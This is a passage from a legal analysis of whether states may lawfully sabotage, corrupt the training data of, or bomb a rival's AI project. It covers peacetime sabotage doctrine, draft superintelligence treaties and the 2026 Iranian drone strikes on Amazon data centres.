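This puts A's strategists and lawyers at odds. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal which activities would provoke severe sabotage, because a rival that knows where the line is is less likely to cross it by mistake, though they accept that some ambiguity can also deter. A's lawyers would want a lot of ambiguity, because a published ultimatum would be the best evidence of an illegal threat.

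### Reactors and AI projects

All of this would be easier for A if a training run were like a nuclear weapons programme. Even that comparison would not make a strike lawful, as Israel learned after Osirak, but it would give A more to argue with. The two kinds of project differ in ways that matter to each part of the case:

| | Nuclear programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | Reactors produce power and medical isotopes, but highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses | One model may help to design both medicines and weapons |
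| Intent to attack | Work on warheads points to a military purpose | A run may look the same whether the state wants profit, defence or conquest |
| Treaty limits | Most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons | No treaty limits how capable a model a state may train |
| Inspection | International inspectors account for nuclear material | No international body inspects training runs |

Civilian use affects both necessity and proportionality. If B's data centre serves hospitals, A must count the harm of cutting them off, and B can truthfully describe the building as civilian. A could respond that B would say the same if it were hiding a military programme there. This is often true of dual-use technology and gives A a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't show that B is hiding such a programme.

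Intent is harder to establish for an AI project than for a bomb. A government that designs a warhead has chosen to build a weapon, even if only to deter others, whereas B may only be trying to build the best AI system it can. A's strongest answer is that B's project may be more dangerous than a bomb. Nuclear rivals have lived alongside each other for decades because each could retaliate. If B's lead made retaliation impossible, A would have no later chance to correct a mistake. Even so, the scale of the possible harm does not show that B intends to cause it.

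The absence of treaty limits on AI weakens A's case. In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court said that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted. Some states later quoted this passage to the Court in the nuclear weapons case. If B may build any weapon not forbidden by a rule it has accepted, it may surely train a model. Iraq and Iran had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required them to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection. A breach of that treaty does not entitle other states to bomb the offender, but it lets them cite a specific broken promise, while A could cite only its own fears.

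Inspectors would help both sides. In the Osirak case, the head of the atomic energy agency could testify about how much material Iraq held and how it might misuse the reactor. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, but seeing a building does not reveal what its computers are doing. They propose AI-assisted inspections and ways of verifying where chips are. If B accepted such checks and passed them, A's claim of necessity would fail. If B refused and strengthened its defences, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this to confirm hostile intent. But states also defend their computers against thieves, and B may refuse inspection because it fears losing its designs.

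A new treaty could supply some of what is missing. Under *Article XII*, the draft clause that invokes Article 51, members could hack, seize or bomb facilities if they had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or was about to start. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. They would have to announce what they were attacking and why, and stop once the danger had passed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends a similar article, arguing that explicitly permitting narrow airstrikes as a last resort would make the ban more credible.

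If B had joined such a treaty, A could say that B had agreed to these measures in advance. Lawyers would still dispute whether a government can consent to a future bombing that its successors may oppose. If B had not joined, the treaty could not take away its rights, since treaties bind only the states that accept them and the Charter prevails over conflicting agreements. The drafters also permit attacks on non-members, but those attacks would be lawful only if the drafters' reading of Article 51 is correct.

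That reading would carry more weight if most of the world signed the treaty, because the signatures would be clear evidence that states regarded preventive force against superintelligence as lawful. The members would also have given up the technology themselves, which none of A's three arguments requires A to do. A could not rely on the treaty to bomb B while continuing its own project, six months behind B's.

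## Legal arguments for sabotage, and for attacks on data centres during a war

State A's case for self-defence is weak because A has no evidence that B is going to attack. A could avoid needing that evidence by damaging B's project with means too mild to count as force, as the early steps of MAIM envisage, or by attacking the project during a war, when the legality of a strike depends largely on the target's military role.

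### Sabotage without self-defence

In a 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully hold back China's AI research by corrupting Chinese developers' training data. They said they were not advocating this.

Corn and Jensen first ruled out arguments that depend on Chinese wrongdoing. They thought China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack or even a use of force, and that in most cases it did not unlawfully interfere in American affairs. But American sabotage might be legal even if China had done nothing wrong. They thought that corrupting data would probably not be a use of force, and they found no rule against cyber sabotage itself, just as there is none against spying. An operation would then be illegal only if it broke some other rule, and they concluded that a carefully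 designed one might not break any.

They also point out that states have often sabotaged one another in peacetime. In 1916, for example, German agents blew up munitions in New York harbour to keep them from the Allies. But a joint German-American commission held Germany responsible in 1939, so the example supports their case less than it seems to. It shows that states commit sabotage, not that they have a legal right to.

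### The use-of-force threshold

The first rule that sabotage might break is the ban on force in Article 2(4). Many hostile acts are too mild to count as force, and lawyers call the minimum severity the *use-of-force threshold*. The threshold for an armed attack is higher, so a state may suffer illegal force and still have no right to use force in self-defence.

Suppose state A corrupts state B's data, and B's model makes more mistakes. Nothing breaks and nobody is hurt, so most lawyers would say that A has not used force. If A's operation wrecks the chips in B's data centre, as a small bomb would, most lawyers would call it force. The difficult case is an operation that damages no machine but sets B's work back a year and costs it a billion dollars. France and the Netherlands have both said that a cyber operation without physical effects might be force.

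Pobjie, in *Prohibited Force*, finds "genuine uncertainty" among states and scholars about what Article 2(4) covers, most of it about less severe acts. One of her examples is an American cyber attack on Iran in June 2019, which followed Iranian attacks on oil tankers. Lawyers disagree about whether force requires physical effects, a minimum gravity or a hostile intention. She proposes weighing such features together, without requiring all of them in every case. That would give lawyers a common way to argue about A's operation, but they could still weigh the features differently.

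This is open texture of the kind Hart described, and a government can exploit it in two ways. It can read "force" narrowly to defend sabotage, or read "armed attack" broadly to claim self-defence. A would have trouble arguing both, because it would have to call B's training run an armed attack while denying that ruining the run was even a use of force.

### Stuxnet and unclaimed operations

Stuxnet, malicious software that became public in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. Because it broke machinery, Stuxnet is probably the best candidate for a cyber operation that amounted to a use of force. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that some of its experts thought Stuxnet had reached the level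 of an armed attack. Yet according to Corn and Jensen, no state has called it a use of force.

Iran also did not call Stuxnet a use of force, but it had its own reasons to keep quiet. Doing so would have drawn attention to the damage and put pressure on the government to respond. Iran's silence is therefore poor evidence that it thought the operation lawful. The attackers' silence is no better, because a government that hides an operation does not express a belief that the law permits it.

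An attacker gains a good deal by offering no justification. It sends no Article 51 letter, so other governments have no argument to examine or reject, and none to copy, which was Chayes's worry in 1962. The victim also has to prove who was responsible before it can make a legal complaint. *Scenario 23*, a worked example from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, makes this fairly easy, because the vaccine research that hackers steal goes to another state's health ministry and their techniques match those of that state's intelligence service. But a victim whose model has turned out worse than expected may not know that anyone has interfered.

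Hurd's account explains little about unclaimed sabotage, because a government that denies an operation cannot use the law to make it legitimate. Goldsmith and Posner's theory can explain it easily, since a state that expects no retaliation has no reason to hold back. Governments might keep sabotage secret because they fear legal criticism, but they also fear retaliation and want to use the same methods again.

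A cannot hide its sabotage from B if it also wants to deter B, because B will not be afraid to start another training run unless it knows that A ruined the last one. Once B knows, it can accuse A publicly, and A needs a legal argument after all.

### Coercion and sovereignty

Sabotage that does not amount to force may still break the rule against intervention. The International Court of Justice has defined a prohibited intervention as one that uses coercion on a matter a state may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Corn and Jensen argue that the legality of corrupting data depends mainly on the result the saboteur intends. If the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected choice, the operation might be coercive.

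On a narrow reading, coercion means forcing a government to change its policy. State A would coerce state B if it ruined one of B's training runs and threatened to ruin the next unless B gave up the project. If A secretly made B's model worse and demanded nothing, B's government would not be under pressure to change its policy, so A would not have coerced it. The narrow reading therefore treats secret sabotage more leniently than an open ultimatum, although secret sabotage may do more harm.

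A broader reading of coercion removes most of this advantage. Britain's Attorney General said in 2022 that an intervention can be coercive if it deprives a state of control over matters it is free to decide. While no treaty restricts advanced AI, B is surely free to decide whether to develop it, and the purpose of A's sabotage is to take that choice away. Corn and Jensen's conclusion is more convincing for an operation that slows B slightly than for one that stops B from building the system.

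Lawyers also disagree about whether violating a state's sovereignty is illegal in itself. Corn has argued elsewhere that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, not a rule that a state can break. His opponents reply that states and courts have long treated some acts, such as flying over a country without permission, as violations of sovereignty even when they were neither force nor intervention. Britain agrees with Corn about cyber operations, but France does not. On the French view, A would probably break the law as soon as its operation had effects on computers in B's territory.

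This disagreement is better evidence for indeterminacy than most of the arguments about striking first. Governments have publicly stated opposite views, no court has chosen between them, and the legality of much of the sabotage A might attempt depends on which view is correct.

### Excuses for illegal sabotage

If the sabotage broke one of these rules, A could try to excuse it as a countermeasure. *Teaching Old Law New Tricks* (Payne, 2016) applies the law of state responsibility, which governs countermeasures, to cyber operations. But a state may take countermeasures only in response to another state's illegal act, and B has done nothing illegal by preparing to train a model.

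If B had illegally hacked A's electricity grid, A could take countermeasures, but only to make B stop and repair the damage. A would normally have to call on B to stop first, and the effects of its countermeasures would have to be reversible as far as possible. Ruining a training run would fit these conditions badly, because A would be using the hack as an excuse to act on its fear of B's AI. And because countermeasures may not involve force, A could not wreck B's chips in response to any wrong short of an armed attack.

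Corn and Jensen's longer chapter also reviews a plea called *necessity*, which is separate from the condition of the same name in self-defence. It can excuse a state for breaking a rule if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Unlike a countermeasure, it does not require an earlier wrong by the other state, so it suits A better. The International Court said in 1997 that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but A's analysts had put the chance of an attack at 6 per cent. A state also cannot rely on the plea if it helped to create the danger, and A is in the race too. Like a countermeasure, the plea cannot excuse the illegal use of force.

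### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

The law is very different once two states are at war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another damaged a third centre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Customers across the Gulf lost access to banking, payment and delivery services. Iran claimed further strikes on Amazon's facilities in Bahrain in April and July. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that by September Amazon had told customers it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its zones in the Emirates.

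Iranian media said the March attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. heise online's *Iran* warned that nobody could verify this, and that Iran might have invented the reason after hitting the buildings by accident. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later gave different reasons. In April they said they were responding to the killing of Iranians (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai*, 2026). In July they cited an American attack on an unfinished nuclear plant (Kamiar, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

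In war, an army may attack only *military objectives*. A building such as a data centre counts as one if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt applied these two tests in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. They thought a centre that processed military intelligence or ran military AI would easily pass, but they knew of no public evidence that the Amazon centres did either. The Pentagon generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, but armies like computing power close to the fighting because it reduces delay.

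They also noted that Iran's stated reason was bad. An attacker has to establish what a building is used for before bombing it, and if the building's use remains in doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat it as civilian. They concluded that the strikes were illegal if no army was using the centres or almost certain to use them, but that the public facts were not enough for a definite verdict.

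Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, judged the strikes more harshly, calling them likely war crimes. They too found no public evidence of military use, but were more willing to draw a conclusion from its absence. They also argued that even if American forces had been using the centres, an attack might have been indiscriminate, because a drone cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building. They relied partly on a passage in the Tallinn Manual about attacks for which a more precise cyber weapon is available, so this argument is strongest if Iran had such a weapon.

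Governments and lawyers disagree about how the law treats buildings with both military and civilian uses. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel hold that any qualifying military use makes the whole building a target, so an attacker need not count the loss of the civilian servers inside. The Red Cross thinks the attacker must count it. If American forces were using Amazon's centres, Iran could therefore have defended its choice of target by citing the American and Israeli view. It would still have had to consider harm to people and to other buildings, including foreseeable deaths from hospitals losing their systems.

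The later reasons are harder to defend than the first, because they describe retaliation. Some lawyers think a state may still attack civilian property as a *reprisal*, to make an enemy stop breaking the laws of war. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026) explains that the state must first demand an end to the violations, exhaust other means and give a warning, and that it may direct reprisals only at the state responsible. Bahrain was not responsible for an American attack on an Iranian nuclear plant. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the strikes partly as an attempt to restore deterrence and impose economic costs, and neither is a military advantage in the legal sense.

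Klonowska and Schmitt deliberately set aside whether Iran had any right to use force in the Emirates and Bahrain. Even if Amazon's data centres there were proper military targets, Iran would still have needed a right of self-defence that extended to those two countries.

### AI projects as wartime targets

The United States and Israel also hit data centres, reportedly bombing at least two in Tehran on 5 March (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, *In the Line of Fire*, 2026). On 6 April an airstrike destroyed the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology, one of Iran's leading universities. The centre supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel had said it would attack military infrastructure inside universities, but a Sharif professor told the Associated Press that the university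 was "purely academic".

The strike on Sharif is probably the closest real case to bombing a rival's AI project, although nobody has shown that the attackers wanted to set back Iranian AI. Their motive would matter little legally if the building was a military objective. During a war, a government that feared a rival's future models could therefore bomb the rival's data centre and justify the strike solely by the rival army's use of it.

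If A and B were at war, the status of B's data centre would depend on its work:

| What B's data centre does | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| Runs a model that helps B's army choose targets | Yes, if destroying the centre would hinder the army |
| Fine-tunes a model that the army is using | Probably |
| Trained such a model last year and now serves only banks | No, because past use is not enough |
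| Will train a model that B's army has ordered | Yes, if A has reliable evidence of the plan |
| Will train a general model that the army might adopt | No, because a possible military use is not enough |

The second answer follows Ioannis Kalpouzos, a law professor who told The Intercept (2026) that a data centre could become a target if it is currently training a model used in military operations. The last two follow from the rule on *purpose*, meaning intended future use. Just Security explains that a commander may act before the military use begins, but only on reliable evidence that the enemy intends it, not on worst-case assumptions. A's fear that B's model would bring lasting dominance is a worst-case assumption.

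The United States takes a broader view of military objectives than most states do, and includes objects that help sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil that the enemy exports to pay for its army. On that view, A could perhaps bomb a data centre because its income financed B's war. American companies own many of the world's largest data centres, so the United States has more to lose than most states if its enemies adopt the same view.

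### How the room for argument compares

When A claimed self-defence in peacetime, its lawyers had to predict what B would do with a system that did not yet exist. They can defend sabotage without that prediction, and because governments disagree about coercion and sovereignty, they have serious arguments on those points. But those arguments cover only limited damage, and they become much weaker if A wrecks equipment or tries to end B's project.

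The law allows far more destruction during a war, and A would not have to show that an attack was imminent each time it chose a target. The tests for a military objective are clearer than the disputed rules on sabotage, but outsiders can rarely check the facts. Armies rent space on commercial computers, and cloud companies may not know what their customers run on them. A government can therefore claim that a data centre has a military use, knowing that others cannot disprove it, even though the law requires it to treat a building as civilian when in doubt. Opponents who interpret every rule correctly may still be unable to show that the government has broken one.

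A could not lawfully start a war just to make B's data centre a target. The continuing-conflict argument is dangerous because it seems to remove that obstacle. A could combine it with a claim that B's army rented computers in the building, and then present the strike as an ordinary act of war.
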